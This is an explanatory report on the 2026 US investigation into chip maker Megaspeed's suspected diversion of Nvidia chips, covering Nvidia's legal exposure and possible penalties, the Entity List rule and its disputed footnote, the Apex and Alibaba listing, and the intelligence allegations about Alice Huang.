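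EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to a request from the Justice Department. Prosecutors often ask other agencies to hold back so that two sets of investigators don't question the same witnesses. Headlines such as the one on Stanciuc (2026), *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, suggest that Nvidia got the inquiry shut down, but the newspaper's own sources said officials moved the case to protect it from any suspicion that Kessler's conversations had compromised it.

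The dates also count against the simplest version of the story. The New York Times described the Commerce inquiry as "active" in October 2025, about two months after the email. The case eventually became a criminal investigation, which is worse for Megaspeed and doesn't obviously help Nvidia. Nvidia's approach probably contributed to the transfer, but more likely because it frightened officials than because anyone did what Nvidia wanted.

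The transfer could still have done harm. The $787 million batch of November 2025 reached Megaspeed around the time Commerce stopped work, and the Entity List rule came a year later. It is unknown whether Commerce would have acted sooner if its team had kept working.

YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) claims that someone told investigators to clear any contact with Nvidia through Kessler. That would matter more than the email, because Nvidia's records are among the best evidence of where the chips went. But YAC News is a little-known outlet, and requiring contact to go through one senior official could also have been meant to prevent more private approaches. Commerce has not said who gave the order.

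A Commerce spokesperson said the department had been "aggressively enforcing its rules" and had acted "strictly by the book". A week later, the departments issued the joint statement, partly to "address inaccurate information circulating in public reporting", but did not identify the reports they considered inaccurate. They confirmed that Justice took over at some point after the June 2025 check, but gave no date, did not mention Teter's email or Kessler, and neither confirmed nor denied a pause. Their account suggests that the handover followed naturally from a successful inspection, while the unnamed officials say a scare over the email caused it, and both accounts could be partly true.

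Democrats in Congress are examining whether Nvidia's contacts influenced the case, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026). The email matters fairly little to Nvidia's legal position so far. A company lawyer commits no crime by asking about an investigation, and an obstruction charge would need evidence of a corrupt purpose, which nobody has produced. What Teter and Kessler said to each other beforehand is still not public.

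### Singapore's investigation

Singapore's police and customs service began their own investigation in February 2025, and the government says no other country asked for it. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, so sending a chip to China against American rules is not in itself an offence there, but lying to a supplier or to customs about the chip's destination can be. The police are therefore investigating possible false declarations in server purchases by several companies, including Megaspeed.

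The servers passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia and never entered the Singapore market. Police wanted to know whether someone had sent them from Malaysia to somewhere else, contrary to the declarations. They could not learn this from Singaporean paperwork alone, so they asked other countries for records.

They also asked for help with Supermicro, an American server maker whose information they considered relevant. The Ministry of Home Affairs says Supermicro gave limited cooperation and that Singapore raised this with US authorities on 7 July 2025. The ministry has asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help several more times since September 2025 and says it has received little. It does not say that Supermicro's servers went to Megaspeed, and its investigation also covers other firms. Even so, it is odd that Washington promised the "full extent of the law" against Megaspeed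 while, by Singapore's account, giving so little help to a foreign police force investigating the same company.

Singapore took Alice Huang's passport in June 2025. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show she had committed an offence over the declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from coming back to Singapore. They returned her passport on 26 February, and she left the same day.

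The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. None of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began, so officers may never interview them. The police made no finding on US export law, which they had no power to apply. The most useful result for the American case is that Alice Huang misled the police about her role. If she had more control than she admitted, Nvidia's conclusion that Megaspeed was not a Chinese company looks less reliable.

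Since February 2025, Singapore has charged four people and four companies with offences that include fraud by false representation in the purchase of servers. The charges carry up to 20 years in prison. The ministry describes these cases separately from the Megaspeed investigation, which *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (Constantin, 2026) also lists as ongoing. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed on 24 November that the investigation was continuing and said Singapore was working with the United States on enforcing chip controls (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). Closer cooperation could help American investigators, because Singapore can compare what buyers declared with where the servers went.

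### Megaspeed's defence

Megaspeed denies breaking any law. In December 2025 it said there was "no evidence" of illicit chip transfers, and it has since said that its controls are designed to comply with US and local rules. On 15 November 2026 it called itself a "legitimate and lawful business" and said that claims in the press "are not supported by verifiable evidence". The Associated Press noted that the company did not respond to specific allegations.

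The company has hired outside lawyers to investigate internally, in addition to the census of its chips that it announced three days earlier. The same law firm may be doing both. A census that officials could verify would largely remove the suspicion that chips went to China. It would not show whether Megaspeed was run from China, since a Chinese-controlled company could have all its chips in the right place.

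Megaspeed also stresses that Alice Huang has left. Her departure helps its reputation somewhat but does little for its legal position, because a company remains responsible for what it did under a former chief executive. Apart from the November 2025 batch, nearly all the imports that reporters have traced arrived while she was in charge.

A more serious point in Megaspeed's favour is that no prosecutor has filed a charge, although American investigators have had the case since 2024, have visited the company's sites and have Nvidia's sales records. Criminal export cases are slow, particularly when the witnesses and goods are abroad, so the delay doesn't prove innocence. But the public evidence against Megaspeed still consists mainly of missing chips and suspicious connections.

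### What would make Nvidia liable

Nvidia could be liable even if it never sent a chip to China itself, but in most versions of the case the government would have to prove some knowledge on Nvidia's part. Under US export law, BIS can impose civil penalties on an exporter that ships goods without a required licence, even if the exporter made an honest mistake. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully, which broadly means knowing that the conduct was illegal.

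The supply chain gives Nvidia some protection from the civil rule. In the best-documented shipments, Aivres sent the servers to Malaysia. If Nvidia delivered the chips to Aivres inside the United States, then Aivres was the exporter. To charge Nvidia, BIS would probably have to rely on General Prohibition Ten, which forbids anyone to sell or otherwise deal in controlled goods with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. BIS can also charge a company with causing or aiding somebody else's violation.

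The regulations define "knowledge" to include an "awareness of a high probability" that something is true. BIS can infer this awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. In its guidance, BIS tells exporters not to "self-blind" and to resolve warning signs before going ahead with a sale. Criminal courts generally require stronger proof of deliberate ignorance, namely that the defendant believed there was a high probability of the fact and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

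The many warning signs included Megaspeed's Chinese origins, its elusive registered owner and a roughly 90-fold rise in its total assets during 2024, to almost $3 billion. Nvidia's sales between the first official warnings in late 2024 and the ban in June 2025 are the hardest to defend, because the company could no longer say that nobody had raised the matter.

But knowing that a customer is under investigation is different from knowing that it is breaking the law, and selling to such a customer is legal. Nvidia checked Megaspeed's ownership, visited its sites and, by its own account, asked the government whether it had to stop supplying the company and was told no. If that account is accurate, proving that Nvidia acted wilfully would be very hard, because people who mean to break a rule don't usually ask the regulator about it first. The defence would be weaker if Nvidia had withheld something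 important when it asked.

Nvidia could also be separately liable for what it told the government. BIS prohibits false or misleading statements in its investigations, and knowingly lying to federal investigators is a crime even if no one smuggled a chip. The obvious risk is the count of partners' sales, which was 50,000 chips too low, according to Bloomberg. Nvidia relies on server makers for such figures, so an error is more likely than a lie. The discrepancy would be much more serious if emails showed that someone at Nvidia knew the right number.

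An American company is generally responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work if they intended, at least partly, to benefit it, so the government would not have to prove that Huang or any other senior manager knew. Nvidia could be liable if a regional sales manager ignored a clear warning to win an order. Individuals can also be charged. Supermicro announced in August 2026 that an inquiry led by its board had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to smuggle Nvidia hardware to China (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). A criminal trial involving one of its co-founders is still due in 2027.

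### How large a penalty could be

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the maximum penalties. The civil maximum for each violation is the greater of twice the transaction's value and a fixed sum, which was $374,474 after the 2025 inflation adjustment. The criminal maximum is $1 million per violation, and individuals can also go to prison for up to 20 years.

This example is hypothetical and does not describe anything Nvidia is known to have done. Nvidia sells a server maker $200 million of restricted chips in four equal orders. After the second order, the server maker tells Nvidia's sales staff that the final customer has its headquarters in Beijing. The staff fill the last two orders anyway, and nobody has a licence.

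Nvidia knew about the violations in two orders of $50 million each. The maximum civil penalty is twice their value, or $200 million. If prosecutors also proved that the staff knew they were breaking the law, the Act would allow a criminal fine of only $2 million for the two violations. But a general federal sentencing law permits a fine of up to twice the gain from a crime. If Nvidia made $60 million on the two orders, that fine could reach $120 million, and a court could also order the company to forfeit its proceeds.

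Settlements are usually well below the maximum. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay BIS $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion of drives to the Chinese company Huawei. That was about 27% of the value of the sales, when the law allowed 200%. In setting a penalty, BIS considers whether the company reported the problem itself, whether it cooperated and how good its compliance programme was. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said his concern is whether Nvidia had "a culture of compliance", which is close to what BIS would consider.

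Nvidia could easily afford any of these sums. Its data-centre business sold about $315 million of products a day in the financial year to January 2025, so the $200 million civil penalty would be less than one day's sales. The New York Times counted nearly $2 billion in shipments. Even if BIS treated all of them as violations by Nvidia, the maximum penalty would be just under $4 billion, or about 3.5% of that year's data-centre sales. The $4 billion figure is almost certainly too high, because the $2 billion is the value of whole servers.

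A restriction on its trade would hurt Nvidia far more than a fine. BIS can take away a violator's right to export and ban others from supplying it with American goods. When BIS did this to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, ZTE had to halt its main operations within weeks. The US government seems very unlikely to do the same to Nvidia, because much of the American AI industry depends on it. A settlement with a fine, outside audits and a suspended export ban would be more realistic, and BIS has used that combination before. The usual time limit for such cases is five years, so Nvidia could remain exposed over the June 2024 delivery until the middle of 2029, and over the November 2025 batch until late 2030.

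## What the Entity List rule changes for Nvidia

Nvidia was already refusing to sell to Megaspeed, and the listing makes that refusal a legal duty. The same duty now applies to the server makers and resellers that Nvidia's ban failed to stop. The listing also affects support for the machines Megaspeed already has. Critics and the government disagree about how many of Nvidia's chips the listing covers.

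### The rule and the seven companies

BIS filed the rule, Federal Register document 2026-23999, on 23 November 2026, with publication due two days later. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026), the rule took effect the day BIS filed it, so exporters did not have those two days to adjust.

The document is almost certainly a final rule, as Bot Mutiny reports, because BIS normally adds companies to the list that way. ChinaTechNews calls it an interim rule, probably confusing it with the interim rule on data centres that BIS had issued the week before.

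The seven companies, under the countries where the rule lists them, are:

- Malaysia: MSFusion Sdn. Bhd., PT Megaspeed International and Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd
- Singapore: Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited, Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. and Swiftdata Pte. Ltd.
- Thailand: Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd.

The subsidiary Speedmatrix ordered most of the hardware that reporters have traced. "PT" is the usual prefix of an Indonesian company, so BIS presumably has a Malaysian address for PT Megaspeed International. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the other six firms are seen as Megaspeed affiliates. Apex, however, was a customer.

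All seven entries have the same terms. Suppliers need a licence for "all items subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations, and BIS will presume that it should refuse. Besides AI chips, the regulations cover most commercial goods of American origin, including many that normally need no licence for export to Malaysia, so even an American hard drive now needs one if Speedmatrix is the buyer. The requirement also applies when a listed company is the final user, so Megaspeed can't avoid it by having a landlord buy the servers.

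BIS said it listed the companies because of a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion. That reason covers possible future involvement, so BIS could list a company without believing it had ever diverted a chip. The listing therefore adds no public evidence about where Megaspeed's missing chips went.

The listing also covers only the companies it names. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that would have extended every listing to companies at least half-owned by listed firms, but it suspended that rule in November 2025. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, a Megaspeed subsidiary that isn't one of the seven named can buy American goods for itself, as long as it doesn't pass them to a listed company and no other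 rule requires a licence. Suppliers would be wise to treat an order from such a subsidiary as a warning sign.

### Whether the listing reaches chips made in Taiwan

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, made the first public objection the same evening. He wrote on X that the rule "has ZERO effect!" because Commerce had left out the provision that would have stopped Megaspeed from buying AI chips. Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026) sets out his argument.

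The dispute is about which goods are "subject to the EAR". The regulations apply mainly to goods, so Nvidia's chips are not covered just because the company is American. They cover anything inside the United States, anything of American origin, and foreign products that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts. A chip shipped from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia may meet none of these tests.

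The US government uses foreign direct product rules to control such chips. These rules cover a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. Some of them apply only to companies that have a particular footnote beside their name on the Entity List. For example, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains that footnote 5, which concerns chipmaking tools, brings a foreign-made product under the regulations if it is the right type of product and is going to a company with that footnote. The footnote missing from Megaspeed's entry is almost certainly footnote 4, which BIS introduced in 2022 for advanced computing and supercomputers.

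The listing covers only items subject to the regulations. McGuire argues that it therefore does not ban shipments of Nvidia's chips to Megaspeed, because the chips are all made in Taiwan and, without the footnote, nothing in the listing brings them under the regulations. He says Commerce had applied the footnote to every other Chinese company it listed over access to AI chips.

BIS agrees that the listing covers only items subject to the regulations, but says advanced chips already are. According to a Commerce official, existing rules give BIS authority over all AI chips shipped abroad, so the listing needs no extra provision to cover them. BIS's spokesman, Thomas Wackman, said, "It is now unlawful to export any advanced SI chips to Megaspeed", including chips made outside the United States. (SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.) The ban applies only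 to exports without a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the better argument on advanced chips, partly because McGuire accepts that the new country-wide controls require a licence to send chips to Malaysia. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect four days before the listing, imposes that requirement on Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, the three countries where the seven companies are listed. BIS can require a licence for a Taiwanese-made chip only if the chip is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), in which case a listing that covers "all items subject to the EAR" also covers the chip.

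McGuire also overlooks that some of the hardware shipped from the United States. Aivres, the Californian server maker, flew its June 2024 delivery to Speedmatrix from Los Angeles. Goods that leave the United States are subject to the regulations wherever they were made, so a similar delivery today would fall under the listing even without the footnote.

But BIS's argument depends on the country-wide controls staying in force, and they are an interim rule, open to public comment until 18 January 2027. If BIS withdrew them, an advanced chip going directly from Taiwan to Malaysia could fall outside the regulations again, and the listing would not cover it either, unless investigators showed that Megaspeed was really headquartered in China. With the footnote, the listing would have covered the chip anyway. Withdrawal is a realistic worry because the Trump administration announced in May 2025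 that it would not enforce the previous worldwide system, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued about four months earlier.

*US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) points out a more immediate gap for weaker chips. The controls that BIS relies on apply to chips above certain performance thresholds, whereas footnote 4 also covers many products below them. BIS used the footnote for companies in China even though other rules already covered advanced chips going there, so it presumably thought the footnote added something.

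The readings lead to different results for three hypothetical shipments to Speedmatrix:

| Shipment | Without the footnote, as McGuire reads the rule | As BIS reads the rule |
|---|---|---|
| An H200 server flown from Los Angeles | The listing applies because the server leaves the United States | The listing applies |
| A GB300 rack sent directly from Taiwan | Only the country-wide licence requirement applies | The listing applies as well, with a presumption of denial |
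| A weaker chip sent directly from Taiwan | The listing does not apply | The listing probably does not apply |

For the GB300 rack, the disagreement affects how BIS would treat an application. ChinaTechNews reports that BIS decides applications under the country-wide rule case by case, which gives a buyer some chance of approval, while the presumption of denial gives Megaspeed almost none. BIS could refuse under either rule, so the missing footnote makes little practical difference to the most valuable hardware as long as BIS wants to keep chips from Megaspeed.

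McGuire says Commerce may have omitted the footnote by mistake while trying to look tough, or someone may have left it out on purpose to weaken the listing. He doesn't know which, and he has no evidence of intent. The Commerce official's answer suggests that BIS thought the footnote unnecessary, but this doesn't explain why the bureau had used it so often before. BIS could add the footnote with a short amendment.

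### What Nvidia loses

The rule does not reduce Nvidia's current chip sales to Megaspeed, because Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. It does make resuming sales harder. Without the rule, Nvidia could have taken Megaspeed off its no-sell list and resumed sales, subject to the new country-wide licences, if the company's planned census had accounted for every chip. Now either Nvidia would need a licence that BIS reviews under a presumption of denial, or Megaspeed would have to be removed from the Entity List.

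According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a committee adds companies to the Entity List by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so a single department on the committee can keep Megaspeed listed. Nvidia should probably treat Megaspeed as a permanently lost customer, though it can easily afford the loss.

The listing changes more for sales through other companies. Nvidia's no-sell list bound Nvidia and perhaps some partners through their contracts, but about $787 million of its hardware reached Megaspeed five months after the ban. Now a server maker or distributor that supplies Megaspeed without a licence risks a penalty, even for an honest mistake. This should help Nvidia, which has struggled to control where its partners send its chips.

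The rule also makes a future lapse harder to excuse. Until November 2026, partners could read press reports about the inquiry into Megaspeed, but no public list barred them from supplying it. Megaspeed is now on a list that exporters routinely check. If Nvidia supplied a server maker knowing that the chips were probably going to Speedmatrix, it could no longer argue that the customer's status was unclear. The remaining risk is an unlisted buyer, such as a new subsidiary or a trading company that later hands over the machines.

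The listing does not require Megaspeed to switch off or return the chips it already has, but servers need replacement parts, software updates and technical help to keep running. Stanciuc notes that listed firms struggle to get spare parts and updates for equipment they already run. A large cluster could keep working for a long time by taking parts from broken machines, though its capacity would gradually shrink.

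Spare parts are the only trade Nvidia is known to have continued after its ban. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission, but neither Nvidia nor the department has said publicly whether that permission survived the listing. An Entity List entry normally removes the licence exception for replacement parts. Unless Commerce had given Nvidia a specific licence and left it in place, Nvidia would have to apply again and would probably be refused.

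BIS was more lenient in its 31 May 2026 guidance on the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies than in the Megaspeed listing. According to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*, the guidance neither required data centres to stop using restricted chips nor cut off the servicing of servers. BIS was trying to stop future deliveries without disrupting equipment already in use. The basic terms of the Megaspeed listing don't exempt such equipment, because a replacement circuit board counts as an "item" just as a new server does.

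The regulations generally exclude software that anyone may freely obtain and share, so Megaspeed can keep using open-source tools. Proprietary software, private fixes and technical advice from Nvidia's engineers can require a licence. The country-wide rule also covers software and technology related to advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An engineer who explains to Speedmatrix how to repair a faulty rack could therefore break the rules without shipping anything.

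Nvidia will have to check its support accounts, software licences and partner systems as well as its order book. The obvious place to start is Megaspeed's Cloud Partner status, which it still had in November 2026. Technical material or unreleased software that came with the status might count as an export, though a listing in a partner directory does not. These checks will cost Nvidia little, and the bigger danger is that one department keeps helping a customer that another has cut off. That would be a violation even if the help was worth only a few thousand dollars.

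A shortage of parts could also give Megaspeed a reason to sell or dismantle its machines. The listing mainly restricts what the seven companies can receive, not what they can sell, but the country-wide rule requires a licence to transfer advanced chips within Malaysia, which makes an open sale difficult. If Megaspeed broke up its clusters, it would be harder for investigators to match chips to Nvidia's records and for Nvidia to show that the hardware had stayed where it said it was.

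### Apex and Alibaba

The listing of Apex could have wider consequences for Nvidia because it involves Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies. The rule does not name Apex's parent, but Alibaba responded on Apex's behalf within a day. Apex's registered address is Lazada One, a Singapore building leased by Alibaba and its online shopping business Lazada, according to *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026).

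Alibaba called the listing "erroneous". A spokesperson said that Apex had never diverted any advanced computing chips subject to US export controls, according to *阿里巴巴回应子公司被列入美实体清单* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 观察者网. Alibaba promised to use every legal means to protect its rights and reputation.

The denial may be true and still not address the risk of diversion, which BIS gave as its reason for the listing. It also does not address the deposits of more than $3.6 billion recorded in Megaspeed's internal documents, which could indicate a disguised purchase even if Apex never moved any chips. BIS listed Apex before Reuters published those records, so it presumably had its own evidence about the relationship.

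In June 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba to its separate 1260H list of companies it considers linked to China's military. Alibaba sued, and in October a federal judge in California sided with it over related restrictions on lobbying. The Entity List is harder to fight in court because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies. Alibaba would probably have to show that BIS had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. It can also ask the committee to remove Apex, but every department would have to agree.

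The listing may not change much for Apex where advanced chips are concerned, because the 2023 headquarters rule already required a licence to supply Apex with them. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in its May 2026 guidance that the requirement covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The listing adds a presumption of denial and covers a much wider range of goods.

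The guidance also affects the Megaspeed investigation. The Next Web reports that, on one reading of the rules, the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule left overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms in an ambiguous position for almost a year from May 2025. Trump administration officials disputed that there was any gap. The November 2025 batch of GB300 chips arrived during that period. If investigators showed that Megaspeed was a Chinese company, its suppliers could argue that the licence requirement was unclear when they shipped those chips. They could not make that argument about the June 2024 delivery, which came before the period began.

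Alibaba itself is not on the Entity List, and a subsidiary's listing does not extend to its parent. Nvidia can still seek approval to sell the H200 to other parts of Alibaba if they qualify as vetted customers. It will need to make sure that Apex is not the real user of anything it sells them, which the shared address makes harder. Nvidia would lose more if Beijing retaliated or Washington listed the whole group, but the reports from late November show no sign of either.

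### Why BIS acted on 23 November

Revell (2026), in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, reported the listing at 4.57 p.m. Eastern time, hours after Nvidia's board had brought Huang back. No public document or named official connects the two decisions, but people understandably suspect coordination, because Trump had assured the board that Huang's return would not threaten national security, and acting against Megaspeed the same day made that assurance easier to defend.

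BIS probably began preparing the listing before Huang's reinstatement, even though a rushed decision would also fit McGuire's theory of a drafting error. The committee had to agree on seven companies in three countries, and Commerce had already filed its data-centre rule on 16 November, the week Nvidia's board was publicly ruling out Huang's return. Someone may still have chosen the date deliberately.

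Coincidence is also possible. If political pressure had made a listing certain between 16 November and 4 December, and BIS had picked one of the 14 working days in that period at random, the chance of its falling on the day of the reinstatement would have been about 7%. That is low enough to justify questions about coordination but far too high to prove it.

Better evidence suggests that pressure from Congress and the cabinet brought the listing forward. The week before, Republican Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a bill that would have forced Commerce to decide on Megaspeed within 30 days. House Democrats had asked for records of the investigation by 20 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly blamed Commerce for the delay, saying that other departments wanted the listing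 but "Commerce had the pen". By acting when it did, Commerce avoided a deadline set by Congress. Commerce had also investigated Megaspeed for two years without listing it, so new evidence is unlikely to have arrived by chance in the same fortnight as the scandal.

BIS may have waited so long because it was cautious about China. Trump said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had simply been careful not to upset Beijing, but Trump was defending a member of his cabinet and had a reason to make the delay sound deliberate. Other decisions fit his account. BIS first suspended its rule on affiliates in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, and it extended the suspension on 9 November 2026, two weeks before it listed Megaspeed.

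Ricketts says the State, Treasury and War (Defense) departments supported the listing. Stanciuc reports that four departments had wanted it for months. If all four had votes on the committee, they could have outvoted Commerce, but there is no public record that anyone called a vote. Bessent's remark about the pen suggests that Commerce could hold up a listing by not preparing the rule, even when a majority favoured it.

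The criminal investigation is another possible, though weak, explanation for the delay in listing Megaspeed. Prosecutors sometimes prefer not to alert a suspect, but Megaspeed had known of official interest since at least the inspection in June 2025, and the press made the inquiry public later that year. The joint statement of 16 November also did not give the investigation as a reason.

Most likely, Commerce's control of the drafting and caution about China delayed the listing until the scandal made further delay too damaging. It is unclear from the evidence whether the White House timed the listing to help Huang. The delay hurt Nvidia. If BIS had listed Megaspeed in June 2025, with the usual footnote, the $787 million batch could not lawfully have reached it that November without a licence. The law would then have backed Nvidia's ban while its partners were still delivering.

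## The relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, and the intelligence allegations

Jensen Huang's affair with Alice Huang exposes Nvidia to two risks. Megaspeed may have received better treatment than other customers, and Chinese intelligence may have gained access to confidential information through her. By the end of November 2026, nobody had published evidence of either. Jensen Huang has admitted being unfaithful to his wife, but almost everything known about the spying allegation comes from unnamed US officials who spoke to The New York Times.

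### How they met and did business

Alice Huang had ties to Megaspeed's Chinese parent, 7Road, long before Megaspeed took its present name. Scribner (2026) reports in *What we know about the mystery woman* that in the 2010s she worked for Shanghai Hexi Investment Management, which had investment links with 7Road. In 2019 she sold 7Road a cloud business, according to documents compiled by Tesari AI, a national security startup.

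Shanghai fund manager Kang Wei introduced Alice Huang to Jensen Huang. Morales (2026), in *How Shanghai fund manager Kang Wei introduced his wife Alice Huang*, calls Kang her husband, while The New York Times' *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026) calls him a business partner whom people often introduced as her husband. The headline on Morales' article also attributes a $7.5 billion smuggling operation to Kang. No authority has established that Megaspeed smuggled anything, and the sum far exceeds Bloomberg's total for the company's imports.

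Reporters have documented two business events that Jensen Huang and Alice Huang both attended. At the Taipei party in June 2024, Jensen Huang was entertaining several of Nvidia's large Asian customers. Parker Schmitt, who runs the software firm NetThunder, told The New York Times that Alice Huang bet his group she could get Jensen Huang to join them, and that Jensen Huang appeared at once. He brought two other Nvidia executives, and a person close to the company said he had planned to come anyway. The second event was a dinner with AI suppliers that Jensen Huang hosted in Taipei on 22 May 2025, during the Computex trade fair. Reuters included video of Alice Huang at the dinner with its report on her departure from Megaspeed.

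Chip companies routinely court large customers this way, so neither event shows anything improper. But Schmitt's story suggests that Alice Huang wanted others in the industry to see how easily she could reach Nvidia's chief executive. That impression was useful to a young company that needed lenders, landlords and customers, even if Jensen Huang did nothing else for it.

### How the relationship lines up with the sales

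Jensen Huang's email to staff gives no dates for the affair, and the officials who spoke to The New York Times said only that Alice Huang's contact with Chinese intelligence overlapped with at least part of it. The dates of her known dealings with Nvidia and of Megaspeed's purchases are better established.

| Date | Alice Huang | Megaspeed and Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Appears in company filings as managing director for eight months | Nvidia approves Megaspeed as a partner within four days |
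| June 2024 | Attends the party in Taipei | Large deliveries begin within weeks and reach about $1 billion in three months |
| Spring 2025 | Is in contact with a Chinese intelligence officer, according to US officials | Megaspeed buys heavily before 15 May |
| May 2025 | Attends Huang's dinner on the 22nd | Commerce asks Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Loses her passport to the Singapore police | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its no-sell list |
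| August 2025 | Leaves Megaspeed, by the company's account | The no-sell ban is in force |
| November 2025 | Is still without her passport | A further $787 million of hardware arrives |
| February 2026 | Gets her passport back and leaves Singapore | The no-sell ban is in force |
| Autumn 2026 | Is in contact with the intelligence officer until about now, according to US officials | BIS puts Megaspeed on the Entity List |

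The dates in the table make it hard to attribute all of Megaspeed's business to the affair. Nvidia approved the company a year before the first known public meeting. If the affair began in 2024 or later, it can't account for that approval, though Kang's earlier acquaintance with Huang might.

Nvidia also cut Megaspeed off about a month after the dinner, which would be surprising if Jensen Huang were protecting Megaspeed, though Commerce's request for records had left Nvidia little choice. The November 2025 hardware arrived after Alice Huang had left, so it is better evidence that hardware was getting past the ban than of a favour to her.

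The dinner looks worse in hindsight because US officials had already warned Nvidia about Megaspeed. Reporting through the end of November does not show whether those warnings had reached Jensen Huang before he dined with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's head, or whether the dinner came before or after the Commerce Department's request for records that month.

### What US officials say about Chinese intelligence

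The New York Times reported on 29 October that the US government regarded Alice Huang as a Chinese intelligence asset, meaning someone who supplies an agency with information or help, and that electronic surveillance of her had picked up Jensen Huang (Esposito, 2026, *Trump’s Billionaire Pal Targeted in Mystery Woman Spy Plot*). On 7 November, *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO* (Moon, 2026) relayed a claim that the Ministry of State Security had recruited her. Scribner adds that she was reportedly meant to gather information and to influence Jensen Huang's feelings about selling AI chips to Chinese firms.

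The New York Times published the most detailed account on 22 November. It reported that Alice Huang was in touch with an officer of the ministry from the spring of 2025 until the autumn of 2026, and that US agencies have evidence that Kang worked with the same ministry. The officials also said the intelligence included shipping records that show their roles in a network of South-East Asian companies that included Megaspeed.

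*Spy scandal that engulfed Trump White House takes a dark turn* (Boggioni, 2026) summarises a further report, from 8 December, that widened the allegation to other Megaspeed executives, some of whom still work there. Officials suspect some of these executives of being assets too. Investigators are examining whether Megaspeed was set up specifically to obtain advanced chips for Chinese companies, but the officials had seen no evidence that the ministry created it as a front.

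The claim of contact is probably the strongest, because surveillance can establish directly that two people were in contact. Recruitment is harder to establish because it depends on what Alice Huang agreed to do. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens and organisations to cooperate with intelligence work, and a businesswoman who knew the head of Nvidia might have found it difficult to refuse a meeting. Contact that lasted more than a year goes well beyond a single meeting, but she could still have been reluctant. The officials' claim that she shared information with Beijing is the weakest, because nothing published describes any such information.

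Alice Huang probably could not travel for eight of the roughly 18 months of alleged contact, because the Singapore police were holding her passport. During those eight months, the officer must have met her in Singapore or communicated with her remotely. Remote contact is more likely, and easier for American agencies to intercept, which fits the claim that they learned of the contact through electronic surveillance.

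Officials have not said publicly whether Kang was already working with the ministry when he introduced Alice Huang to Jensen Huang. If he was, the introduction may have been part of an operation. If he began later, the ministry may have taken advantage of an existing connection. According to The New York Times, officials are still trying to work out how long Kang and Alice Huang worked with Chinese intelligence.

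Most outlets carrying the story repeat The New York Times, so it has less independent support than the amount of coverage suggests. The newspaper has cited several people with knowledge of the intelligence reports, and its accounts have been consistent over six weeks, so the reports probably exist and the newspaper probably hasn't badly misread them. Outsiders still can't check whether the agencies interpreted the contacts correctly. Some of the sources may have wanted to embarrass the White House, which had known of the matter and taken no action.

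### What Huang, Beijing and the Justice Department have said

Jensen Huang admitted to much less than was alleged. In his email of 8 November, which Nvidia published as *A Message to Our Company*, he wrote that he had been unfaithful to his wife and that there was no excuse. He did not name Alice Huang or mention Megaspeed. On the "national security concerns raised in news reports", he said only that the board had begun an investigation and that he would cooperate fully.

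China's government called the spying allegations "baseless vilification and smearing", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Opens Independent Investigation* (2026). Beijing would presumably have denied them even if they were true, so the denial is weak evidence against them. Alice Huang and Kang did not respond when The New York Times asked them for comment on 22 November.

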